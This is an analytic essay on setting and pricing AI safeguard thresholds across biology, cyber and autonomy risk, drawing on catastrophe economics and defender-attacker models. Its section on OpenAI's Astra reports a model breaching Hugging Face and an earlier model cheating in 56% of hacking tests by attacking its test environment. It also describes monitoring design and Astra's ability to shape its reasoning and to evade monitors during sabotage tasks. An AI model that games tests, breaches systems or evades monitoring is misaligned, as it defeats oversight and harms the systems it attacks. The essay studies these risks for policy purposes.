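
Surveys on the probability of human extinction would give a number that is hard to use here. Suppose a respondent gives a 5% chance over the next century. Spread evenly, that is one in 2,000, or four million statistical deaths, a year. But the respondent may think that nearly all the danger lies in one decade. The equal-harm rule also requires an estimate of how much of the danger comes from a model that has just reached a particular threshold, which the survey answer doesn't provide.

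### Could any two of these be equal?

| | Biology | Cyber | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the estimate covers | Large epidemics that people cause | Losses from particular kinds of attack | Contribution to a catastrophe |
| Unit | Yearly probability, or deaths | Dollars a year | Words |
| Period | One year, often 2028 | One year | The models covered by each risk report |
| Main evidence | Natural epidemics, a few past plots, one laboratory trial | Reported attacks, ransom payments, recovery costs | Model tests, staff opinion |
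| Spread | 200-fold across the middle half of forecasters | 200-fold between the ends of a 90% range | Cannot be calculated |

The two 200-fold figures measure different things. The biology figure describes disagreement among people, leaving out the half with the most extreme views. The cyber figure is the range from simulated experts, who agreed with each other more than the human experts did. The real uncertainty is probably wider in both domains.

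Only biology and cyber have numbers that can be compared. At Righetti's biological threshold, AI would add about 12,000 deaths a year. To match that harm, a cyber threshold would have to be set where AI adds about $170 billion a year to cyber losses if each death is valued at $14.2 million, or $105 billion at the $8.75 million Righetti uses. Nobody has worked out which hacking test would show that a model could cause losses on that scale, and Murray and colleagues' scenarios are too narrow to use for this.

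Even matching best estimates would be weak evidence that the harms are equal. Suppose a developer's best estimate was 1,000 deaths a year at both thresholds, each with a 90% range whose top is 200 times its bottom. If the errors were lognormal and independent, there would be about a 31% chance that the true values differed by more than a factor of ten, and only about a 24% chance that they were within a factor of two of each other. The developer could say it had aimed for equal harm in both domains, but it couldn't credibly claim to have achieved it. Correct values of H wouldn't be enough either, because a test that misses a capability, or a safety margin that makes the developer act early, changes the point at which the threshold takes effect.

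These estimates don't clearly show that the two thresholds are unequal. The high end for small-business ransomware, 205 deaths a year, is below 1,200, the low end of Righetti's range for biology past the threshold. But this compares one type of cybercrime with a whole class of biological attack, and it relies on the simulated experts. If the human experts were right and losses were ten times as high, the ranges would overlap.

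The expected harm from autonomy can't be compared with that from either of the other domains. Anthropic's August ratings don't make the comparison possible. According to rud.is, neither misalignment nor help with known chemical and biological weapons rose above "low". But if "low" can cover probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred, and the disasters differ in size, then two risks with the same rating could have almost any ratio of expected harm.

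Comparisons within a domain are more reliable. Righetti estimates that AI which also helped attackers discover new viruses would raise the toll from 14,000 deaths a year to about 50,000. Both figures depend on the same guesses about how many people want to start an epidemic, so if those guesses are ten times too high, both tolls fall but their ratio barely changes. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the paper on the first forecasting survey, reports that the experts' median rose to the same 1.5% for several different AI capabilities. A developer could reasonably use that result to set two biological thresholds at about the same expected harm, but it has no comparable evidence for matching a biological threshold to one in cyber or autonomy.

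## What safeguards cost and how much harm they prevent

Besides H, the cost rule needs k, the yearly cost of each safeguard package, and e, the fraction of expected harm the package removes. Developers have published a fair amount about both, but they usually report costs as a share of computing power and protection as a test score. Converting these figures into k and e requires some assumptions.

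### What counts as a cost

Safeguards use computing power and staff time. They can also delay a model, and they block some legitimate work.

Some of these costs are modest. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $400,000, although the estimate excludes the computing used by the attacking models. Delay can cost far more. If a new model were worth $10 billion a year more to its users than the model it replaced, releasing it two weeks late would cost them about $380 million.

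The k in the trigger formula is the cost to society, which can differ from the developer's lost revenue. Suppose a customer would pay $200 for a security check that is worth $300 to them and uses $50 of computing. If a filter blocks the check and nobody else can do it, society loses $250, of which $150 is the developer's lost profit. If the customer buys an equally good check from a rival at the same price, the developer still loses $150, but the rival gains it, and society loses only a little of the customer's time.

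Society's loss can also be larger than the AI developer's. A volunteer who maintains free software may pay the developer nothing, so the developer loses nothing by blocking their work. But if the volunteer would have found a flaw in software that thousands of companies use, all of those companies are worse off.

Blocking defensive work can also lead to more successful attacks, and this harm is easy to count twice. Suppose expected harm is 200 statistical deaths a year, and a filter prevents attacks that would cause 100 of them but causes 20 deaths by leaving flaws unpatched. The filter averts 80 deaths on net, so e is 0.4 instead of 0.5. Since e already includes those 20 deaths, k shouldn't include them as well.

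### Filters for CBRN weapons

The best cost figures are for Anthropic's classifiers, AI systems that check conversations for help with CBRN weapons and block what they flag. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but it increased computing costs by 23.7% and made the model refuse another 0.38% of harmless requests. The new version adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests.

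Most of the saving comes from checking in two stages. A detector that uses very little compute reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes only about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare this design with three others. Anthropic paid people to attack each of the four designs and recorded a serious weakness whenever an attack got detailed answers to most of a set of dangerous questions.

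| System | Computing cost, relative to the older system | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100% | 19 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both sides of the conversation | 150% | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 28% | 9 | 0.036% |
| Internal detector first, larger classifier if needed | 3.5% | 5 | 0.050% |

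The older system refused 0.073% of live requests in this comparison, while the 0.38% in Anthropic's announcement comes from the original 2025 paper. Refusals fell by about a third from the first figure, or by 87% from the second, and the third system in the table refused even fewer requests. The improvement in protection is uncertain, because the new system's rate of 5 per million is based on one weakness found in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older system. If the two systems were equally strong, a result at least this favourable to the new one would still occur about 15% of the time.

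This fall in cost could lower a threshold considerably. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on computing to answer a trillion requests, and each wrongly refused request costs its user 10 cents. The first version would cost $2.75 billion a year, with $2.37 billion for computing and $380 million for refusals. The new one would cost $150 million, with $100 million for computing and $50 million for refusals. If each version removed 80% of expected harm and the price of risk were $10 million per death, the trigger would fall from 344 deaths a year to about 19. Using a wrongful refusal rate of 0.073% for the first version would lower its trigger only to 305, because computing makes up most of its cost.

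The loss averages 10 cents, but it falls mainly on biologists, because most people never ask about virology. SecureBio tested OpenAI's safeguards on harmful and benign biology requests. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 82.9% of the harmful requests, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but also 4.7% of the benign ones, up from 1%. If biologists send 1,000 benign requests for every harmful one, the stricter safeguards refuse about 220 more benign requests for each additional harmful request they stop. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much those answers would have been worth, and nobody has published an estimate.

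None of these test results measures e, because a filter that blocks 95% of jailbreaks doesn't necessarily remove 95% of the harm. An attacker can keep trying until something works. The one serious weakness in Anthropic's new system took 30 hours to find, which would put off a casual user but probably not someone prepared to spend months making a weapon. But many attackers who get past the filter will fail in the laboratory. The closest thing to an estimate of e is still the forecasters' view that jailbreak protection and DNA screening would together remove 68% of the risk of a large epidemic.

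### What OpenAI did about Astra

OpenAI's Astra is the best-documented case of the burden that cyber and autonomy safeguards place on a developer. That burden began before OpenAI had assessed the model. After another OpenAI model breached Hugging Face, the company stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way to execute code, then decided workload by workload what could resume.

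OpenAI's two-week training pause covered reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) on the latest models it intended to release. It held its largest planned run for longer. After warning on 7 August that Astra might be Critical in cyber, OpenAI required its strictest security for all work on the model. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold, and OpenAI said the new security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no dollar figure.

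OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It was still holding back some smaller experiments. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI released the model on 3 September, at first to a limited set of business customers. By 8 September, Astra was rolling out in ChatGPT, according to WBAP's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Is Rolling Out* (2026). The model went from a possible Critical rating to release in only 27 days. OpenAI doesn't say when it would otherwise have released Astra, so the length of the delay is unknown.

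Monitoring is the only safeguard with a cost figure. Cheap detectors check every piece of text that a model produces during monitored work and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The overhead is roughly 20% of the monitored computing, though it varies a lot between workloads. At that rate, a developer with $5 billion a year of monitored computing would pay about $1 billion a year for monitoring.

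That is close to the 23.7% overhead of Anthropic's first classifiers, which later fell to about 1%. OpenAI's monitors may have less room to improve because they already start with detectors that use little compute. Their task is also harder, since they examine long sequences of actions instead of single answers. OpenAI now runs similar monitoring on customers' use of Astra with tools, at what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost".

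OpenAI's tests provide some evidence of how well these measures work. In its cyber tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to its system card that the absence of failures in such tests does not establish reliability.

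Monitoring may also become less effective as models improve. It relies partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. In one test, OpenAI told models how to write that reasoning, such as by alternating upper and lower case. When the reasoning was of moderate length, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%. A model that can control its reasoning this well might be able to hide a plan. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade monitoring when asked to carry out certain sabotage tasks. That evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to do so. OpenAI's alignment tests suggest that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions.

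A safeguard also has to be switched on to prevent harm. OpenAI believes that its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but it had turned them off for testing, so e was zero for that workload.

### Restricted access for defenders

Most cyber skills are useful for both attack and defence, so blocking them for everyone seriously hinders defenders. OpenAI accepts that limits on Astra will also stop some agencies and businesses from fixing their own weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Defenders had already faced high refusal rates from several developers' models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

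OpenAI's response is Daybreak, a restricted-access programme. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Blue gives approved defenders a general model without its outer layer of cyber filters, and Red gives them a specialised model trained to refuse less. On advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% by default and 2.0% with Blue access, while the Red model completed 95%. Applicants must verify their identity, sign legal attestations and accept monitoring, and individuals also need hardware security keys.

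Blue makes a big difference for more routine defensive work. By default, Astra completes 2.4% of requests to show that a vulnerability can be exploited, but with Blue access it completes 92%. The cost of the filters therefore depends on how many legitimate defenders have that access. If defenders in the programme did 80% of this work, about 26% of it would go uncompleted, compared with 98% without the programme. Some of the uncompleted work reflects the model's limits rather than its filters. However, a criminal who steals an approved account gets the same help, which lowers e.

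OpenAI's *Daybreak* page offers defenders $1 billion in credits. The credits are valued at OpenAI's prices, and much of the computing might cost the company less, so they may add less than $1 billion to k. They could also reduce H if defenders use them to fix flaws before criminals find them. In November 2026 the company added a newer specialised model, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This training addresses the separate danger that a model working for an honest user attacks something it shouldn't.

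### Leaving the skill out of the model

Access tiers don't work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. The Chinese company Moonshot instead removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) links the decision to growing fears about AI-powered hacking.

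The previous version, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, so removing the material undid about a sixth of the improvement between the two versions. The removal needs almost no extra computing once the model is running. Its main drawback is that defenders also lose the skill and can't apply to get it back. Attackers with enough money and expertise may be able to restore it by retraining the model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) pointed out that nobody outside Moonshot could check the figures when the company announced them, because it hadn't yet released the weights.

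### Security that serves every domain

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without filters, monitoring or access limits, for biology as easily as for hacking. Securing the weights therefore protects against harm in every domain. OpenAI encrypted Astra's weights in response to a cyber threshold, but the model was also rated High in biology, so the encryption helps protect against biological misuse too.

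OpenAI lists its defences against theft, including access controls, network isolation and dedicated monitoring, but not what they cost. No developer seems to have published what it would cost to keep out a hostile state's intelligence service, although this could be among the most expensive safeguards.

Even with a precise figure, the developer would have to divide the cost of security among domains, because the cost rule requires a k for each one. Suppose security costs $600 million a year and removes 40% of expected harm in every domain. Suppose also that expected harm is 60 deaths a year in CBRN, 60 in cyber and 30 in autonomy, and that the price of risk is $10 million per death. The trigger in each domain then depends on how the developer divides the $600 million.

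| How the developer divides $600 million | CBRN trigger | Cyber trigger | Autonomy trigger | Thresholds that fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to CBRN | 150 | 0 | 0 | Cyber and autonomy |
| Equally | 50 | 50 | 50 | CBRN and cyber |
| In proportion to harm averted | 60 | 60 | 30 | All three |

Nothing about the security itself makes one of these divisions correct. Accountants could defend any of them, and a developer that wanted to delay could choose the one that suited it. But the developer has only one decision to make, which is whether to buy the security. It should add up the benefits across domains and start when

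λ × (e₁H₁ + e₂H₂ + e₃H₃) = k.

In this example, security prevents 24 deaths in CBRN, 24 in cyber and 12 in autonomy. At $10 million per death, preventing those 60 deaths is worth exactly $600 million, which equals the cost of security, so the developer should start now. If it assessed each domain separately and counted the full cost against each one, it would wait until harm in a single domain reached 150 deaths a year.

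Once the security is in place, the developer can calculate a trigger for each of the other safeguards from its additional cost and the harm that remains. In this example, 36 deaths a year remain in CBRN. A $150 million filter that prevents half of these deaths, or 18, would cost about $8.3 million per death averted, so it would also be worth buying.

The equal-harm rule doesn't require dividing a shared safeguard's cost among the thresholds, because cost doesn't affect when they are triggered. But the rule can still lead a developer to skip a shared safeguard that is worth its cost. If each threshold's limit were 100 deaths a year, none of the three would be triggered, and the developer would pass up security that averts 60 deaths at an acceptable price.

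### When rivals offer the same capability

A developer's safeguards prevent less harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Attackers who lose access to the best model can switch to an open one that is about as capable as the best model of half a year earlier.

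In the earlier five-year example, harm doubled every six months, and a $600 million cyber package removed half of it. If the best open-weight model is six and a half months behind the best closed model, it would enable about 47% as much harm. Blocking every attacker from the closed model would therefore avert at most 53% of the harm, because attackers could switch to the open-weight one. If the package blocks only half of them, the share of harm it averts, e, falls from 0.5 to about 0.26. The level of harm that triggers the package then rises from 120 deaths a year to about 227, which delays the package by five and a half months.

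This probably overstates the effect, because attackers can't switch models easily. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so running it takes expensive hardware or a hosting company that might notice the misuse. It also did worse in a practical test by British and American government evaluators. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, while the most capable US models completed 28.5, according to NIST, the US standards agency. However, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The gap may also have narrowed, because K3.1 Pro came out a week after Epoch AI's estimate.

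A developer's safeguards may also limit the dangerous capabilities of rivals' models. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for cyberattacks, so those outputs would contain few examples of such attacks. The Decoder suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3 does better on general tests than on hacking. If so, Anthropic's filters have prevented some of the harm that attackers would have done with Kimi, and an estimate of prevented harm based only on Anthropic's users would be too low.

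The larger problem is that every developer can make the same argument about the others. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, expected harm is 300 deaths a year, and a package costs each company $600 million. If only one company adds the package, attackers switch to the other and no deaths are averted. If both add it, they avert half the harm, or 150 deaths, at $8 million per death, which is worthwhile if averting a death is valued at $10 million. But each company, taking the other's behaviour as given, would find that its own e was zero. A regulator should therefore calculate a single e for all the companies it can bind. Even then, open-weight models from other countries may limit how much harm those companies can avert.

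### The price a developer acts on

The trigger formula also works backwards. If a developer starts a package as soon as it seems worth the cost, the price of risk it acts on is

λ = k / (eH).

Comparing this price across domains would show whether the developer follows the cost rule, knowingly or not. But the price depends heavily on the inputs. Suppose the invented $1 billion monitoring bill removes half the expected harm, counting only harm from cyberattacks. The price is then $286 million per death prevented if H is seven statistical deaths a year, but about $570,000 if H is 3,500. Both values of H came from defensible choices about which cyberattacks to count.

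A low cost per death averted also doesn't prove that a developer places a low value on preventing deaths. At Righetti's biological threshold, AI adds about 12,000 deaths a year. If a filter cost $150 million and prevented half of them, it would cost $25,000 per death averted. Buying it would show only that the developer was willing to pay at least that much, and it might have been willing to pay a thousand times as much.

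A safeguard that a developer turns down puts an upper limit on what it would pay to avert a death. OpenAI trained Astra with a stricter setting that refuses most cyber requests with both offensive and defensive uses, but applies it only to accounts it considers higher risk. Suppose that extending this setting to everyone would block $2 billion of legitimate work a year and avert 50 more statistical deaths. Declining to extend it would then show that OpenAI would pay less than $40 million per death averted. With enough examples of adopted and rejected safeguards in each domain, an outsider could narrow the range of what the developer would pay.

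Even so, this would be the price the company puts on risk, and the company may care more about its own lost sales than about society's costs. OpenAI's framework also required stronger safeguards once Astra reached Critical, whatever they cost. So the price implied by those safeguards depends on both where the company set the threshold years earlier and what it would choose to pay today.

To estimate OpenAI's price, an outsider would need to know how much the company spends on the computing it monitors, what the paused training delayed, and how much legitimate work its safeguards block. OpenAI could measure or estimate most of this. Finding e × H is harder because it requires an estimate of real attacks with and without the safeguards, including attacks that would have moved to rival models. For misaligned AI, neither e nor H has a published value, so the price could be almost anything.

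## When risks interact or attackers choose among them

The cost rule treats the value of a safeguard in one domain as independent of safeguards in other domains. That works well enough when the safeguards are small and the dangers are unrelated, but the worst AI risks may not meet those conditions.

### Losses large enough to change the price of risk

Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, ask which catastrophes a society should prevent when each would noticeably reduce everyone's consumption. In their simplest case, two catastrophes are certain to strike at a future date, and each would halve consumption. Society can prevent either one by giving up a fixed share of its consumption now and at that date. An extra dollar matters more when people are poorer, and in this example halving consumption makes it matter four times as much.

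If there were only one catastrophe, society would pay up to 33% of its consumption to prevent it. If a second were also expected, society would pay up to 40% to prevent the first, because people would be poorer in the future and would feel any further loss more. It would pay 60% to prevent both, not the 80% you get by adding 40% for each.

Now suppose preventing each catastrophe costs 35%. Each looks worth preventing by itself, since 40 is more than 35. But once society has prevented one, the future is safer, and preventing the other is worth only 33% of what is left. Society does best by preventing exactly one, although preventing both is better than preventing neither.

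The general rule converts these shares into utility. If preventing catastrophe i costs a share τᵢ of consumption and is worth a share wᵢ, then

Kᵢ = (1 − τᵢ)^(1−η) − 1 and Bᵢ = (1 − wᵢ)^(1−η) − 1,

where η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer (η is 2 in the example). Society should choose the set of catastrophes that maximizes

(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of the (1 + K)s).

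If society is already preventing catastrophe 1, it should therefore also prevent catastrophe 2 only if

B₂/K₂ > 1 + B₁.

In the example, B is 0.67 and K is 0.54 for both catastrophes. The ratio B/K is 1.24, which passes the ordinary test of being above 1 but is below 1.67.

This can defeat any attempt to rank projects one at a time. In another of Martin and Pindyck's cases, preventing the first catastrophe costs a third of consumption and is worth half. Preventing either of two others costs 20% and is worth 37.5%. The formula gives these scores:

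| Catastrophes prevented | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Second only | 1.28 |
| First only | 1.33 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| First and second | 1.39 |
| Second and third | 1.41 |

A government that started with the best single project would prevent the first catastrophe, then one of the others, and stop. It would miss the best plan, which does not include preventing the first catastrophe. Ranking by B/K finds the best plan here but fails in other cases. In general, the government has to compare every combination.

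Martin and Pindyck also make rough estimates for seven real risks, including bioterrorism, which they assume would cost 3% of consumption to prevent. When η is 2, preventing it is worth 4.7% of consumption and belongs in the best plan. When η is 4, preventing it is worth 7.9%, but it drops out of the plan because the hurdle for inclusion rises faster than the benefit.

The hypothetical $2 billion autonomy package would cost about 0.002% of a world economy of more than $100 trillion, too little to make anyone noticeably poorer, but its benefit could still be large. Suppose it removed a danger that society would pay 40% of its consumption to escape. With η at 2, the hurdle for every other safeguard would rise from 1 to 1.67, so a price of risk of $10 million per death, measured before the danger was removed, should fall to $6 million.

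That lower price, λ, would still be the same in every domain. When society can reduce each catastrophe by degrees, and each further reduction costs more than the last, Martin and Pindyck's condition again makes the ratio of benefit to marginal cost equal for all the catastrophes that society partly prevents. The equal-marginal-cost rule therefore still holds, but the right λ depends on the whole plan for preventing catastrophes.

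Spending on AI safeguards could also become so large that a government would have to plan it together with its defences against pandemics and climate change. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person. In most scenarios in Jones's model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk is justified, even with no weight on future generations.

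### When one outcome outweighs the rest

A yearly chance of extinction of 1 in 10,000 amounts to 800,000 statistical deaths a year. At Righetti's biological threshold, AI adds about 12,000. Suppose a developer has $600 million to divide between the two domains, and each $100 million spent in a domain halves the harm that remains there. To minimize expected deaths, it would divide the money like this:

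| Yearly chance of extinction from autonomy | Expected deaths a year | Spent on autonomy | Spent on biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | $271m | $329m |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | $437m | $163m |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | $600m | $0 |

In the last row, spending the whole budget on autonomy still leaves 12,500 expected deaths a year from that risk, so the next dollar would also be spent on it. No existing test can distinguish between these three chances of extinction.

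The equal-harm rule is just as sensitive. With a common limit of 1,000 deaths a year, the autonomy threshold would trigger at a yearly extinction chance of 1 in 8 million. No developer could show that a capable model was below that chance, so in practice the threshold would trigger immediately.

Weitzman (2009) argues in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that more data alone can't settle how likely extreme outcomes are. Suppose that outcomes follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, whose extremes are very unlikely. If we don't know the curve's width, we have to estimate it from a limited number of observations. Allowing for the chance that the true width is larger than our estimate makes extreme outcomes more likely than the normal curve implies, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail.

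Expected harm then depends on whether probability falls faster than harm grows. In Weitzman's model, each doubling in the scale of a disaster divides its probability by a roughly fixed number but squares the loss. However many observations there are, losses eventually grow faster than probability falls, so the expected loss has no limit. Weitzman calls this result the dismal theorem.

To get a finite answer, Weitzman limits how bad the worst outcome can be, based on how much society values its own survival. If that value is 1,000 times a year's consumption, society should give up 83% of its consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If it is 100 times, which is close to the usual values for a single person's life, the same formula gives 33%. The answer therefore depends heavily on a number that nobody knows how to measure.

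Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among a handful of dangers whose worst outcomes might be comparable to those of climate change, but suspects that climate change is the most serious, partly because evidence limits the probability of extreme outcomes from some of the others. Astronomers, for example, know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth. Loss of control over AI has no such record, so on this criterion it looks more like climate change than like asteroids.

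Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that the theorem needs two strong assumptions, a very fat tail and a loss that becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. The second assumption has the absurd implication that society would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, even one in 10^1,000,000. People in fact accept tiny risks of disaster when avoiding them is ruinously expensive.

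Nordhaus seems right on this point. Counting statistical deaths already caps the loss at about eight billion, unless the count includes people who would otherwise have been born later. But a cap doesn't remove the sensitivity that worried Weitzman. Every figure in the budget table is finite, yet the share of the budget that goes to autonomy still ranges from less than half to all of it.

Nordhaus also suggests a test, with earthquakes as the example. A planner could first design building rules for earthquakes with at least a 1% yearly chance, then extend them to earthquakes with a 0.1% chance, a 0.01% chance and so on. If the rules soon stop changing, the tail doesn't matter much. In the last row of the budget table, a developer that ignored yearly chances below 1 in 1,000 would spend everything on biology, while one that included them would spend everything on autonomy. When the cutoff changes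 the allocation this much, a developer should publish both.

Nordhaus's most useful objection for the cost rule is that a planner can't decide what to do from the size of an expected loss alone, however enormous. If no policy can stop the very worst asteroids, those asteroids shouldn't affect the policy. The same goes for AI safeguards. Suppose the chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000, but the safeguards a developer can buy affect only 1% of that danger. The money then acts on 8,000 expected deaths instead of 800,000, and the best split goes back to $271 million for autonomy and $329 million for biology. The equal-harm rule doesn't adjust for this, because its trigger depends on H no matter how little a safeguard can reduce H.

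### Attackers who pick the weakest point

Unlike climate change and asteroids, attackers respond to defences. Suppose attackers can use route A, which would cause 100 units of damage, or route B, which would cause 60. Removing a unit of damage costs $2 million on A and $1 million on B, and the defender has $80 million.

If the defender buys the cheapest reductions first, it spends $60 million to remove all the damage on B and the remaining $20 million to remove ten units on A. It could instead spend all $80 million on A, leaving 60 units of damage on each route.

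| | Left on A | Left on B | Expected damage if attackers use each route half the time | Damage if attackers take the worse route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest reductions first | 90 | 0 | 45 | 90 |
| Equal remaining damage | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Buying the cheapest risk reductions is better if attackers choose without regard to the defences, but equalizing expected harm is better if they look for the worse route. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) supports this with a mathematical model in which a defender facing chance events should concentrate money where it has the most impact, while one facing a strategic opponent should spread it to reduce damage at the most vulnerable sites.

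The second plan also minimizes cost, provided the defender accounts for how attackers respond. As long as A is the more damaging route, attackers will use it whatever happens on B, so money spent on B prevents no damage. The defender can reduce the actual damage only by spending on A, at $2 million a unit. Once both routes stand at 60, reducing the worst outcome by a unit means removing a unit from each, which costs $3 million. Minimizing cost therefore leads to equal remaining damage here, without a separate appeal to fairness.

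This doesn't justify equal triggers, though. The equal-harm rule compares domains before the new safeguards start, but the two routes end up equal after the defender has spent the money. Expected harm also depends on how often attackers take a route, and the 60 units count only the damage if they take it.

Equalizing can be the better choice even when only some attackers can switch routes. Suppose these attackers always take the worse route and the rest split evenly between the two, whatever the defences. Buying the cheapest reductions then leaves an average of 45 units if no attackers can switch and 90 if all of them can. It becomes worse than equalizing once more than a third can switch.

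### When attackers want something else

Equalizing is best in this example because the attackers want to do as much damage as possible. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) models a defender who doesn't know what the attacker wants. This defender sometimes prefers to leave one site more vulnerable, even if protecting it would be free, because protecting it would push attacks toward other sites that may be worth more to the defender.

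Suppose the attackers get more publicity on route B and count damage there double. The defender could spend $58 million on A and $22 million on B, leaving 71 units of possible damage on A and 38 on B. The attackers value those at 71 and 76, so they choose B and do 38 units of damage. Under the equal plan, they would also choose B but do 60. Unequal remaining harm is better here because it steers the attackers toward the smaller loss. If the defender has misread them and they care only about damage, they choose A and do 71 units, compared with 60 under the equal plan. The unequal plan is worthwhile if the defender thinks there is more than a one in three chance that the attackers count damage on B double.

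Bier (2005) explains in a draft report, also called *Choosing What to Protect*, that if the best plan protects both sites, the ratio of their marginal losses must still match the ratio of the marginal costs of protecting them. Unlike in the ordinary cost rule, the marginal losses must include losses from attacks that the protection deflects elsewhere.

Bier finds that when each site has its own defender, the defenders spend too much in total because each ignores the attacks it deflects to other sites. A developer with separate biology and cyber teams could make the same mistake if it credits each team with every attack that disappears from its own domain, including those by attackers who merely moved to the other. To avoid this, management would have to measure the change in total harm. Between companies, underspending seems more likely. The defenders in Bier's model suffer the losses from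 attacks on their own sites, while an AI developer escapes most of the harm from misuse of its models and so has less reason to spend on preventing it.

Some attackers may give up instead of switching. Bier models this by assuming that people attack only when an attack is worth more to them than other uses of their time and money. In the two-route case, suppose attackers who care only about damage give up when neither route offers more than 50 units. The defender can reduce both routes to 50 for $110 million. The first $80 million reduces damage from 100 to 60, and the last $30 million reduces it from 60 to zero, so the last dollars prevent the most damage. This violates the assumption that marginal costs rise, and a defender who stopped when the next unit looked too expensive could stop just short of deterring the attack.

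Bier also concludes that defending a very large number of targets one by one is hopeless, and that raising the attacker's costs may work better. This favors AI safeguards, because refusing to help with an attack raises its cost whatever the target.

Whether the defender should publish its plans depends on what the attacker already knows. In Bier's model, where the attacker knows how much the defender values each site, the defender gains by making its protection public because that helps steer the attack. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, considers a defender who knows better than the attacker which sites are weak. Spending heavily on a weak site reduces the damage an attack there would do, but it may also reveal the weakness. AI developers face a similar tradeoff when they publish detailed descriptions of their safeguards and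 test results for each domain.

### Can attackers switch between cyber and biology?

Most cybercriminals probably can't or won't switch to biological attacks. The ransomware groups that Murray and colleagues modelled want money, and an epidemic wouldn't bring them any. If a developer blocked their requests for malicious code, they would be far more likely to try phishing or another company's model than to attempt a biological attack. Someone who wants to start an epidemic, in turn, gains little from encrypting a small company's files. The skills also differ. A hacker needs a computer and an internet connection, while a biological attack also requires materials and laboratory work.

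Even attackers who want mass casualties face limits. Bier notes that terrorists may lack access to smallpox, or may fear that it would spread to their own communities. But a group that failed to make a virus might switch to a toxic chemical, or to attacking a hospital's computers in the hope of killing patients. States can attempt both kinds of attack, though fear of retaliation may deter them from either. A misaligned AI system with both sets of skills might switch more easily than any human group, but it would still need someone or something to do the laboratory work.

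Nobody seems to have measured how many attackers would move between domains, and a count of them would be misleading because a few terrorist groups or states could account for a tiny share of attacks but a large share of expected deaths. Still, if financially motivated crime causes most cyber harm, switching between cyber and biology is probably too rare to justify equalizing the remaining harm in those two domains. The case for equalizing is much stronger for routes that serve the same purpose, such as several ways into a company's network, and it may also hold for chemical and biological weapons, which OpenAI already tracks together.

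### Automated research affects the other domains

Autonomy is linked to the other two domains through AI research. If AI systems speed up that research, models will reach the dangerous levels of biological and cyber capability sooner. A safeguard that slows automated research may therefore avert harm in all three domains, much as shared security does.

Martin and Pindyck's model can handle links of this kind. If one policy would prevent both nuclear and bioterrorism, they treat the two as a single catastrophe, add up the benefits and count the cost once. In their seven-risk example with η at 4, preventing nuclear terrorism is worth its cost but preventing bioterrorism isn't. A policy that prevented both at the cost of preventing nuclear terrorism alone would be worth adopting.

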